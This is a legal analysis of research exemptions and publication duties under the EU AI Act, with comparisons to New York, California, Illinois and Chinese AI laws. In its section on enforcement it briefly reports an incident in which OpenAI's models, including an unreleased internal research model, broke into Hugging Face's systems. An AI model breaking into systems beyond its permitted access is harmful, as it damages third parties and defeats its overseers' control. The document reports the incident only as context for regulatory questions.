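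Company partners make the sole-purpose condition harder to meet. Suppose a university and a recruitment firm develop a system that ranks job applicants. The university wants to study how such systems discriminate, and the firm wants a fairer product. The project probably fails Article 2(6) because it has two purposes. Private funding alone should not disqualify it if courts follow the GDPR's broad view of research. Article 2(8) still exempts the joint work until the firm sells the system or starts ranking real applicants with it. The firm then has a provider's duties for a high-risk system.

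Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a later commercial use could cancel the exemption retroactively. The Act's wording suggests it could not, because the duties begin when a system is released or used, and Recital 25 excludes earlier research. Even so, the provider of a high-risk system must document its design choices and data, and a team that kept no such records during the research may be unable to reconstruct them. Wernick and Meding therefore advise commercial developers to plan for compliance during the research. A university that expects its company partner to sell the result has the same reason to keep records. But it may not know in time whether the partner will do so, since some funders require a company partner even for projects with no foreseeable application.

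A nonprofit that a developer pays to test an unreleased model cannot use Article 2(6), because the model is a future product. But it can use Article 2(8), which covers "any" testing before release, regardless of who does the testing or who pays. The developer gets less relief. If its model poses systemic risk, the EU's code of practice calls for risk assessment throughout the model's life, including before release, so the nonprofit's results may become part of the developer's compliance file.

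The evaluator's position is less clear if the company's staff already use the model. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. On Pistillo's reading of the Act, internal use can count as putting a system into service, which would end Article 2(8)'s protection before the model's public release. The evaluator would then have few duties of its own, much like the university with a commercial chatbot.

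### Trials with real users

The last sentence of Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from that provision's exemption. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. It does not define "real-world conditions" separately.

Meszaros and colleagues show that it can be unclear what counts as a real-world test. In their example, a device in a hospital room records consultations and sends them to a laboratory, where an AI system makes diagnoses that no doctor sees. If the system's purpose is diagnosis, this may already be a real-world test, even though it affects no patient. If the researchers are only checking whether the microphones and data connection work, it probably isn't.

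Article 60 sets the conditions for trials of high-risk systems outside a "regulatory sandbox", a testing scheme run by a public authority. These include a testing plan, approval from the authorities, the informed consent of participants and a time limit. A university that wanted to try an AI grading system in a real school would have to meet them. The July 2026 amendments extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices, and the new Article 60a lets member states permit trials of AI in some other regulated products, now including machinery.

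Safety researchers more often study ordinary chatbots. Suppose a laboratory trains a chatbot to flatter people and recruits 500 volunteers to see whether flattery makes them more confident in wrong answers. Article 60 does not apply, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system. The study may also fall outside the definition of real-world testing, because the laboratory is not checking whether the chatbot complies with the Act.

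Article 2(6) may offer a better argument for exemption. The sentence on real-world testing in Article 2(8) limits only "that exclusion", and Article 2(6) has no equivalent. A chatbot that a laboratory built and used solely for this experiment could therefore remain exempt even with real volunteers. A regulator could object that scientific research means work under controlled conditions, as in Pistillo's reading. The laboratory could reasonably answer that its study meets that standard if it had informed volunteers, a fixed protocol and ethical approval. Under Recital 25, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, researchers should already follow recognised ethical and professional standards.

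### Research on prohibited practices

Article 5 bans practices such as manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, social scoring, and inferring emotions from people's faces or voices at work or in education. The maximum fine is at least €35 million. Wernick and Meding argue that the research exceptions do not cover these practices. Article 5 prohibits both using and selling AI systems for these practices, so in their view even in-house research could create liability.

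The text of Article 2 suggests that the prohibitions in Article 5 do not apply to exempt research. Where they apply, paragraphs 6 and 8 exclude the whole regulation, including Article 5. Paragraph 12, the exclusion for open-source systems, expressly keeps Article 5 in force, but legislators did not add the same words to the research exclusions. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices also accept that, before release, developers may experiment with techniques that would be manipulative in a consumer product. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they make it unlikely that the Commission would support a case against a laboratory for such an experiment.

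Wernick and Meding's warning is sound for research on systems already on the market. If a university buys a commercial emotion-recognition tool and tries it on students in class, neither research exclusion applies, and the trial could breach Article 5. A team that builds its own tool for the same study has a much better case that an exclusion applies.

Evaluators of commercial image generators face this problem with the two prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026. For child abuse material, their legal position depends on whether national law provides a defence. The ban on sexual images of real people without their consent has no such exception. It applies to deployers only when their purpose is to produce the images, but a red team trying to elicit them arguably has that purpose. The team can avoid this problem by using photographs of adults who have explicitly agreed to the test,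 since the ban does not cover images made with consent. Criminal law still applies to work that is exempt from the AI Act.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Wernick and Meding had called for a revision of the Act or an authoritative interpretation to protect researchers. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 without changing Article 2(6), Article 2(8) or Article 3(63). Its changes to Article 2 concern product legislation and data protection. However, the later start for high-risk duties gives a laboratory that has misjudged its status until at least December 2027 to correct the mistake.

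The most useful change for researchers is probably the new Article 4a, on bias. EU law specially protects data about a person's ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation, but without such data it is hard to find out whether a model discriminates. The Act previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use this data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, where the bias could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

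The group may use the data only if doing so is necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate for the task. It must secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The ban on sharing will make it difficult for another university to repeat the analysis. A group that only studies a commercial model may not qualify, because the article refers to detection "and correction", and an outsider can't correct someone else's model.

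A laboratory that qualifies for the research exemption may be unable to use Article 4a. If the Act does not apply to its system, the permission in that article presumably does not apply either, and the laboratory must find a legal basis in the GDPR's provisions on research.

### Too narrow for universities, or too wide for companies

Several legal scholars think the exemption protects too little. Kostov (2026) finds it remarkable that a complete exclusion can still seem insufficient, and attributes this to the sole-purpose wording. Michèle Finck, a law professor in Tübingen, wrote about a "lost research exemption" in 2025. According to a summary by the University of Tübingen, Finck fears researchers may not get the safe space legislators intended, and wants clearer guidance.

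Others worry that companies will use the exemption to evade the Act's requirements. In 2023, before the Act was final, Liane Colonna asked in the title of a book chapter whether the research exemption is a mechanism for "regulatory arbitrage", or exploiting gaps in the law to escape stricter rules. Meszaros and colleagues describe several ways to attempt this, but expect them to fail because they would probably violate the Act. For instance, a company could divide a diagnostic product into three systems, get approval to test one of them in a hospital, and use the trial to test the other two while claiming that they were still in the laboratory.

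Pistillo is concerned with a larger issue, AI companies' increasing use of their best models to help design and train the next ones. If this counted as scientific research, a company could keep its most powerful system exempt as long as it used the system only for research. Pistillo argues that it does not count, because the company puts the system into service by using it, Recital 97 then treats the underlying model as placed on the market, and the research is product-oriented, since it is meant to produce better models.

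One group of critics worries mostly that the words "sole purpose" could exclude university projects, many of which have company partners. The other worries mostly that companies could claim the exemption under a loose reading of "scientific research". A regulator could take a strict view of research that improves a company's own products and still accept that a university's work is scientific when a partner hopes to benefit from it.

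The fear that the exemption is too narrow seems exaggerated for work inside the laboratory. Most safety projects involve no high-risk system or prohibited practice, and Article 2(8) protects many of the rest, whatever their purpose. The loophole could be more serious, but it depends more on the meaning of "put into service" than on Article 2(6). If internal use did not count as putting a system into service, a company could rely on Article 2(8) for years without ever having to call its work scientific. Pistillo's broader reading would prevent this, but it would also end universities' protection under Article 2(8) as soon as they began using a finished system themselves. They would then have to satisfy the sole-purpose test.

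## Publishing models and code under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's research exclusions are most reliable before a model is released. But most machine-learning projects end with an upload, and a provider's duties begin when a system or general-purpose model reaches the EU market. Whether an academic upload puts a system or model on the market depends mainly on whether it counts as "commercial activity".

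Offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the market, but only if it is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this condition.

### The argument that publication creates duties

In June 2025 Wernick and Meding argued that publishing research can turn a researcher into a provider. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

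1. The exemption for scientific research covers systems and models that researchers develop and put into service. It does not mention placing them on the market.
2. Publishing a model is a separate act from the research that produced it.
3. Supplying a model free of charge can be a commercial activity.
4. A researcher who publishes a regulated system or model can therefore take on a provider's duties.

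The word "regulated" removes most papers from the argument, since a typical paper involves no high-risk system, prohibited practice or general-purpose model.

The first premise fits the wording of Article 2(6), but so does a more generous reading. The article entirely exempts systems and models that researchers built and put into service solely for science. A model that qualifies might stay exempt when researchers pass it to someone else, as long as science remains its only purpose. Wernick and Meding themselves accept that a research partner can use the model directly. The condition is much harder to meet when the model is in a public repository, because anyone can download it for any purpose.

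Wernick and Meding base the second premise on the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of research as systematic investigation aimed at contributing to knowledge. A team can complete its investigation without uploading anything, so the upload may not be part of the research. Wernick and Meding concede that one could also see the upload as integral to research, since conferences such as NeurIPS encourage it. That view seems better, because other groups often cannot check a machine-learning result without the code or the weights, and a result that nobody can check adds less to knowledge.

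But a laboratory gains little by showing that the upload was part of its research, because Article 2(8) and the research exception for general-purpose models both stop applying once the model is on the market.

Wernick and Meding answer three objections to their position. One is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the freedom of science, and Recital 25 commits the Act to respecting it. On this view, Article 2(6) does not mention publication because legislators never meant to regulate it. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act protects scientific freedom through its research exceptions, which do not cover everything scientists do. This reply is correct but incomplete. A court could not invent a new exemption, but EU courts do read ambiguous legislation in light of the Charter, and "commercial activity" is ambiguous. The freedom of science is therefore a good reason to read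 that phrase narrowly.

Another objection is that the Act is product-safety law, and products come from industry, not research. Wernick and Meding answer that the Act also protects fundamental rights, which makes it broader than ordinary product law. Its aims are broader, but that doesn't show that a university upload is commercial, and the Act still uses product-law terms to decide when a provider's duties begin. However, the objection is too broad, because a company's research unit can release a model that serves the company's business.

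The remaining objection, that academic publication is not a commercial activity at all, is the most serious.

### What makes an upload commercial

The main guide to the meaning of "commercial activity" is the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules, last revised in 2022. It describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, which nonprofits can also do. Authorities have to judge each case by factors such as the regularity of the supplies, the characteristics of the product and the supplier's intentions. In principle, occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists don't count as commercial.

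Wernick and Meding think the phrase, as used in the AI Act, covers anything done in a professional context. They point out that a provider can be a public authority or an individual, that the Act exempts only non-professional use, and that many high-risk uses, such as policing, presuppose a public body that may build its own system.

None of these points is conclusive. The exemption for non-professional use is part of the definition of a deployer, so it applies to people who use AI, not those who supply it. A public body that builds a system for its own use becomes a provider by putting it into service, and the definition of "putting into service" has no commercial condition. Public bodies can also engage in commerce, which explains why the Act lists them as possible providers of general-purpose models. If every professional supply were commercial, the condition would exclude almost no one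 but hobbyists.

The Act's partial exemption for open-source models better supports the third premise. Article 53 frees providers of certain free, open models from some of their duties, which would be pointless if a free release could never count as placing on the market. However, companies such as Meta and Mistral have released free models to promote their businesses, and the exemption would make sense even if it covered only releases like theirs. It therefore shows that a free upload can be commercial, but not that a university's usually is.

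The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give a model's first upload to a public catalogue, hub or repository for direct download as one example of placing on the market. Taken alone, this example would cover almost every model that accompanies a paper. However, the next paragraph of the guidelines makes the examples subject to the Blue Guide and the Act's definitions and requires a case-by-case assessment, so the commercial condition still applies.

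Summaries of the rules often omit the condition that distribution be commercial. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's client note, extends placing on the market to "commercial or non-commercial distribution" and cites the guidelines, although the guidelines quote the definition with the commercial condition included. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide for developers, instead says that models developed for research purposes have full or partial exemptions. A researcher who read only one of these would be either too worried about the rules or not worried enough.

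The Blue Guide has become somewhat stricter. An earlier edition stated that sales between consumers were generally not commercial, but the 2022 edition dropped that statement. Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022) notes that this gives more room to argue that private offers on online platforms are commercial. An academic upload is quite different from a private sale, but the change makes it risky to assume that only businesses can act commercially.

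The Blue Guide's factors distinguish commercial from non-commercial academic releases fairly well in extreme cases. A doctoral student might upload one set of weights so that others can reproduce a paper, and never update it. This is very probably not commercial, because the supply is occasional, the product is a research artefact and the student intends it for checking. A nonprofit institute that releases a new model family every year, promotes it to businesses and answers their support requests is much closer to operating in a business context, even if it earns nothing.

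The difficult cases are in between. A busy laboratory may regularly upload models, perhaps twenty a year, but only to accompany papers. Its intentions should probably count for more than the number of uploads. Researchers at companies have the weakest position because their employer supplies the business context. Wernick and Meding worry that a company team could bring its whole development project under the Act by publishing an early version in good faith, before it has a product.

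So the argument succeeds in showing that publication can create duties. It doesn't show that an ordinary academic upload does.

### The open-source rules

A group that may be placing something on the market can still benefit from an open licence. The Act treats open systems and open general-purpose models differently.

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, or fall under the prohibitions in Article 5 or the transparency duties in Article 50. A laboratory's open-source chatbot is therefore not wholly exempt, because Article 50 requires, for example, that people be told they are talking to a machine. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers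 of AI systems* (2026).

Providers of open general-purpose models get narrower relief under two provisions of the consolidated Act, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces. Article 53(2) exempts them from writing technical documentation for the authorities and separate documentation for companies that build on the model. Article 54(6) exempts providers outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. To qualify, a provider must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

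A provider that releases a model under an open licence must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and cooperate with the authorities. The European Commission explains that the policy and summary are required because an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright.

Models with systemic risk lose all of this relief. *Recital 104*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, states that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse such a model from the rules. The relief exists because publishing a model's weights and architecture gives outsiders much of the information that the documentation would have contained. But publication does not fulfil the additional duties for systemic-risk models, which include testing for dangerous behaviour, reducing the risks and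 reporting serious incidents.

### Why a research-only licence forfeits the relief

Under the European Commission's guidelines, an open licence must generally allow use for any purpose, including commercial use. A licence that limits a model to non-commercial research therefore does not qualify as open. Many academic groups release models under such licences and regard this as the cautious choice.

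| Licence or release term | Effect on the open-source relief |
|---|---|
| Non-commercial or research-only use | Lost |
| No redistribution of the model | Lost |
| Extra licence above a certain number of users | Lost |
| Free for academics, paid for businesses | Lost |
| Access only through the provider's website, with paid advertisements | Lost |
| Credit to the original developers | Kept |
| Redistribution under the same or comparable terms | Kept |
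| Identity checks that do not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin | Kept |
| Proportionate ban on uses that seriously threaten safety, security or fundamental rights | Kept |
| Optional paid support | Kept |

The entry on paid support is less certain than the others. The guidelines accept optional paid support, but *Recital 103*, in the European Commission's online edition, counts technical support and other services among the ways of monetising a component and does not say whether optional support is different. The recital also states that putting a component in an open repository is not in itself monetisation.

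A safety team that has trained a model to deceive its users may want other scientists to study it without letting fraudsters use it. The team can verify who downloads the model and prohibit specific dangerous uses without losing the relief, provided that it applies objective criteria, but it loses the relief if it limits the licence to research. This matters only if the model is general-purpose and the release is commercial, though a group that is unsure whether its release is commercial may want to stay eligible for the relief.

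### Four publications

**A paper with code only.** Suppose a university team publishes an attack on chatbots, together with the program that generates hostile prompts and scores the answers, but no model weights. The program is not a general-purpose model, and ordinarily it is not an AI system either, because it only sends text to somebody else's model and records the results. The team therefore has no provider's duties. If others built the code into their own systems as a component, Recital 89 of the Act would also support exempting the team. It spares developers of open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models, from duties towards the companies that integrate them, and only encourages the developers to publish documentation such as model cards.

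Code can count as an AI system if it performs a complete task. A program that takes in CVs, sends them to a commercial model and returns a ranking of applicants might qualify even though the repository contains no model weights. Its developers should treat it like the demo below.

A laboratory might train a small classifier to detect threats in online comments and then upload the weights. The classifier isn't a general-purpose model because it can do only one thing, and the Act's provider duties for high-risk uses apply to systems, not to models. Wernick and Meding therefore suggest that the Act may not apply to a high-risk model published on its own. On that reading, the laboratory can upload the weights without a provider's duties, whether or not the upload is commercial.

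The same reasoning should apply, though with less certainty, to a model that does a sensitive task such as scoring job applicants. Adding a user interface can turn a model into a system, and the Act does not clearly distinguish the two. A company that later builds the weights into a recruitment product becomes the provider of that product.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained with about 1.2×10^24 FLOP is almost certainly general-purpose. When a nonprofit uploads such a model under a permissive licence, the model stops counting as a research prototype if the upload places it on the market.

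Whether the nonprofit is a provider depends on its conduct. A single release to support one paper might not be commercial, but an organisation that spends more than a million dollars on a model usually wants people other than reviewers to use it. If the nonprofit releases successive versions and hopes that companies will adopt them, it should assume that it is a provider. The open licence then reduces its paperwork to the copyright policy and the training-data summary. With a research-only licence, it would also have to provide the full documentation.

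A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission does not require the provider to retrain the model where that would be impossible or disproportionately difficult. Universities that train a model together should agree on who is responsible. The Commission usually regards a consortium's coordinator as the provider, but it may regard the consortium itself as the provider.

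A nonprofit outside the EU has the same duties if it places the model on the EU market. It could try to avoid them by clearly excluding the EU from its licence, but the licence would then no longer be open, and European researchers would lose access to the model.

Groups that upload modified versions of other people's models rarely become providers, because they rarely use a third of the compute used to train the original. If one did, its documentation would have to cover only the modification and the new data. The consequences could be more serious for a safety team that removes the safeguards from a very large open model. If the team counted as a provider, its modified model would have the same systemic-risk status as the original. The team would have to notify the Commission, and releasing the model under an open licence would not reduce its obligations.

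Suppose a university puts a CV-ranking tool on its website for anyone to try, to show how automated recruitment discriminates. The tool could be a high-risk system under the Act, because recruitment is a high-risk use and even a demo can count as a system. Making the code open source would not exempt it, because the open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover high-risk systems. The research exemption is also doubtful once recruiters can use the tool on real applicants.

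The university has two defences. The first is that a single free demonstration is probably not a commercial activity. The second is that whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions and other materials, and a tool intended to demonstrate bias is not obviously a recruitment tool. Both defences are weaker if the site accepts real CVs and returns a usable ranking. The commercial condition does not apply to putting a system into service, and supplying the tool directly to a recruiter for first use could count as doing so. A disclaimer would help little if the site's design invites the use it forbids.

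The university should therefore limit the demo to invented CVs loaded in advance. Visitors would still see the discrimination, and nobody could use the tool to hire. The university has some time to make the change, since the duties for high-risk uses of this kind do not start until December 2027. However, data protection law already applies to any real CV.

### Wernick and Meding's advice

Wernick and Meding recommend that researchers publish models rather than systems, and restrict access and use to research. Researchers should also state that they share the model solely for scientific research and do not intend it for high-risk purposes. Finally, they should require each person who downloads the model to agree that any other use changes its intended purpose, which may make that person a provider.

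This is sensible advice for a model that someone could build into a high-risk system. The exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover high-risk systems, so the researcher loses nothing under the Act by using a restrictive licence. A clear statement of purpose also helps to shift responsibility to a company that ignores it. For a classifier with no sensitive use, the restrictions are unnecessary and make the model less useful to other researchers.

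The advice to restrict use to research can backfire for a general-purpose model, because the European Commission gives that restriction as an example of a term that disqualifies a licence from counting as open. The restriction gives a nonprofit some evidence that its release is not commercial, but if the Commission disagrees, the nonprofit must produce more documentation than it would have under an open licence. Wernick and Meding acknowledge that their interpretation does not suit general-purpose models well. They also doubt how far contract terms can limit a provider's liability, and they warn that disclaimers will not excuse obvious risks or protect a product disguised as research.

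A group that uploads only a model's weights to avoid publishing a system may also fail to meet the open-source conditions. The guidelines require information on how to use the model, including the instructions, infrastructure or tools that others need to build it into a system. Clear documentation and sample code can solve the problem, but more complete sample code makes the upload more like a system.

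A nonprofit with a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP would usually do better to choose an open licence and state the model's purpose in the model card, a short document that describes the model and its limits. The nonprofit can show regulators what it intended by writing, for example, "we built this model to study deception", and this doesn't restrict anyone's rights. If the model is dangerous, the nonprofit can add a specific safety restriction to the licence. Below 10^23 FLOP, a group can usually choose its licence on scientific grounds.

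Wernick and Meding would prefer the EU to confirm researchers' freedom to publish and to give public research institutions the same consideration as small companies. To protect consumers, they suggest labelling such releases "pre-compliant research publications". They also want a separate safeguard to stop commercial developers from using this route to avoid their obligations.

### Official answers and enforcement

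The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines come closest to an official answer, but they are ambiguous about academic models. The Commission raised its compute criterion with research-only models in mind, which suggests little interest in enforcing the Act against them. However, it did not say that publishing by academic groups and nonprofits is non-commercial.

Stakeholders have asked the Commission for more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*, a Commission web page about guidance planned for 2026.

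Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a nonprofit with little income is €15 million. But the Commission has promised a proportionate approach and invites providers to contact its AI Office informally. A company that builds on a nonprofit's model can also file a complaint if it thinks the nonprofit has broken the rules.

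The Commission directed its first known inquiries at AI companies rather than universities. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described safety incidents at these companies as the first test of the new powers, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in late November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. In one incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the repository where many academics publish their work. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports that an internal research model, which OpenAI had never released, had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš uses the case to ask whether the Act covers models that stay inside a company. That question is more urgent for the Commission than whether a university's upload was commercial.

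## Exemptions by institution, size and use outside the EU

A legislature that wants to spare small research groups can exempt a type of institution, regulate only developers above a certain size, or regulate only certain uses of a model. The EU's research exclusions depend mainly on use and purpose. New York explicitly exempts universities, California and Illinois rely on developer size, and China's main rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public.

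### New York's exemption for universities

Section 1426 of New York's RAISE Act exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" from the whole Act "to the extent such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research" on AI models (New York State Senate, *Exceptions*, 2026). It also exempts the Empire AI consortium and its institute, whether or not they are engaging in research. The New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024) defines the consortium as a not-for-profit corporation. The consortium runs the institute, a state-owned computing centre at the University at Buffalo.

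Hardly any university needs this exemption yet, because the Act regulates only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The exemption would matter most to a rich university that trained such a model. Columbia University, for example, takes in several billion dollars a year, so without section 1426 a single training run above that threshold would make it a "large frontier developer" with the same duties as OpenAI or Google.

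The words "to the extent" in New York's exemption allow a project to be partly exempt. Suppose Columbia trained a frontier model to study deception and later sold hospitals access to it. The study would be exempt, but the Act would presumably apply to the sale, which is not academic research. The EU's exemption is stricter because science must be the sole purpose. However, New York does not define academic research, and a project with a company partner could be hard to divide into exempt and non-exempt parts.

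In the amNewYork op-ed *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, Cameron Miller, a management professor at Syracuse University, argued that the exemption was too ambiguous to protect partnerships between universities and industry, and pointed to a cancer research project by Google DeepMind and Yale. The exemption is ambiguous, but the example is a poor one because a university doesn't become a developer under the Act by using a company's model in a joint project. Miller also feared that waiting for government approval would delay models, but the bill did not require approval.

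### A nonprofit, an out-of-state university and a spin-off

Empire AI (2025) lists the Flatiron Institute, a nonprofit research centre in Manhattan, among its members, alongside Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the state and city universities. Section 1426 exempts the consortium, but this exemption does not extend to its members. If Columbia and the Flatiron Institute each trained a frontier model on the consortium's machines for the same scientific purpose, Columbia would be exempt and the Flatiron Institute would not, unless it could show that the consortium was the developer.

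The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) would not be exempt either, because it is not in New York. The Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so MIT could be regulated if it published a frontier model's weights and someone ran the model in Brooklyn. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, had the same geographical scope, but its exemption for accredited universities was not limited to those in New York.

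A university spin-off is an ordinary company, so if it trains a frontier model, it has at least the lighter duties. If the university controls it, the university's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold for the heavier duties, because the Act adds up the revenue of affiliates.

The Act has a gap if a university trains a model and a spin-off then buys it. The June 2025 bill would have treated anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model as its "large developer", provided that the seller kept none of those rights. This would have stopped a company from avoiding the duties by acquiring a model that a university had trained. But the clause would have been easy to avoid, since universities commonly keep the right to use their inventions for research and teaching.

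The New York State Senate's 2026 amendment, *S. 8828*, repealed the whole 2025 text and did not restore this clause. A frontier developer is now someone who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training, which a buyer has not done. The university might have to publish a short transparency report before handing over the model, if the transfer counted as deployment rather than academic research. After that, the spin-off could probably sell access to the model without having any duties under the Act.

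Jones Walker and Baker McKenzie have interpreted the transfer clause differently, and neither interpretation describes the amended law. Jones Walker reads the exemption as available only to universities that don't later transfer intellectual property to commercial entities. Baker McKenzie describes the clause as making the recipient responsible, which fits the 2025 wording better.

### The campaign against the bill

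The university exemption was already in *A. 6453*, the version of the bill introduced in the New York State Assembly in March 2025. The AI Alliance, whose members include New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and other universities as well as Meta and IBM, nevertheless campaigned against the bill. In late November 2025, it began running advertisements warning that the bill would "stifle job growth". Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (*The Verge*), reported that the Alliance had spent between about $17,000 and $25,000 on the advertisements, which may have reached more than two million people.

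The Alliance's campaign is weak evidence that the universities themselves opposed the bill. Field asked nine of them whether they knew about the campaign. Eight did not respond, and Northeastern University had not commented by publication. The only stated reasons for opposing the bill are the Alliance's.

The AI Alliance (2025) objected to the bill in a June letter to the leaders of the New York legislature. It mainly argued that developers of open models cannot foresee or control what others do with them. If developers were liable for later misuse, it said, they might stop releasing large open models in New York, and start-ups would lose access to them. It also called training compute a bad proxy for risk.

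The argument about access would also apply to a university laboratory that needs open weights for interpretability research, although the letter doesn't mention this. Exempting universities as developers would not help such a laboratory if Meta stopped publishing weights. The June bill prohibited releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a cautious company might well have withheld weights because it could not recall them after release.

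But the letter exaggerated the liability. Under the bill, a developer could be liable for harm caused by another person only if the developer's actions were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with a nearly verbatim copy of California's law, and legislators negotiated some stricter provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final version dropped the prohibition on risky releases, which greatly weakened the Alliance's argument. It kept the university exemption, although California's law has no similar exemption.

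### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 does not exempt universities, although the legislature praised the state's "remarkable public and private universities" in the law's findings. The unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains only the compute and revenue tests for coverage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also finds no broad explicit university exemption in SB 53.

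The revenue test would therefore treat a rich university more strictly than a small nonprofit. If Stanford University trained a frontier model, it would have to publish a detailed safety framework, review it every year and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A nonprofit with $20 million in revenue that trained an identical model would have none of these duties, though it would still have to publish a short transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

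The nonprofit would also face less enforcement. In all three states, the main civil penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation, apply only to large frontier developers. But California lets employees who work on safety incidents sue any frontier developer that retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger.

This difference can be defended, because a university with billions in revenue can afford to comply, and paying for the computing with tuition does not make its model safer. But the laboratory that trained the model may have no access to that revenue. The law does not define "gross revenues", so even income unrelated to AI seems to count. In practice, a nonprofit could carry out such a training run only with a very large donation or free time on a public supercomputer.

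California may revise its tests. The Department of Technology must consider academics' views when it reviews the definitions each year, and it must favour tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. The legislature warned in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation, so small groups can't count on a permanent exemption.

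Illinois also has no general university exemption, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines "deploy" more narrowly than California and New York do. In all three states, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model. None of them counts access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model as deployment, and Illinois also excludes access given mainly for "researching" it.

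If a nonprofit trained a frontier model and sent the weights to ten laboratories to study its internal workings, Illinois law would not count this as deployment, so the nonprofit would not have to publish a transparency report first. To avoid that requirement in California or New York, it would have to argue that interpretability research is a form of development or evaluation. The Illinois wording covers research on the model itself, but probably not biologists' use of the model to study proteins. It probably doesn't cover a public download either, because the developer can't know what most people will do with the weights.

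Public universities in Illinois may have another argument for exemption. The Act imposes duties on a "person", and its definition of that term ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that everything else on the list is nongovernmental too. The University of Illinois, a public body, could therefore argue that it is not a "person", but Northwestern, a private university, could not. The argument is uncertain because the list also includes corporations, and the University of Illinois is legally a corporation. New York uses much the same definition, so a public university in another state could make the same argument under New York's law.

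New York's exemption has no effect in California or Illinois. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's law is not expressly limited to developers based in California and may apply beyond the state. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects almost any developer covered by the California or New York law to be covered in Illinois too, if its model is developed, deployed or operated there. A frontier model that Columbia trained and published could therefore be exempt in New York but regulated in Illinois.

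The table shows the likely result if each model took more than 10^26 operations to train and people could use it in all three states.

| Developer or owner | New York | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia University, doing academic research | Exempt | Heavier duties | Heavier duties |
| Stanford University | Heavier duties | Heavier duties | Heavier duties |
| Nonprofit with $20 million in revenue | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
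| Independent spin-off with $20 million in revenue that trained the model | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
| Spin-off that bought the finished model from a university | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none |

### China, South Korea and Japan

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, apply to organisations that use generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such services to the public. The government added this exclusion after publishing a draft in April 2023.

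China's generative AI measures do not cover a laboratory's internal experiments, however large the model. A university that opens a chatbot to the Chinese public takes on a provider's duties, such as using lawfully obtained training data. If the service could influence public opinion, the university must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. A trial with 500 recruited volunteers is harder to classify, because the measures do not define "the public". It is also unclear whether uploading weights counts as providing a service, since the people who download them run the model themselves.

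Other Chinese rules still apply to research inside the laboratory. Since December 2023, universities, research institutes and companies that work in ethically sensitive fields have had to set up ethics committees. Experts must carry out a further review of some projects, including work on algorithms that could mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems in settings that affect safety or health. A team studying whether a chatbot can change people's political views might need this review even if the public never used the chatbot. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting basic AI research but does not exempt it from other rules.

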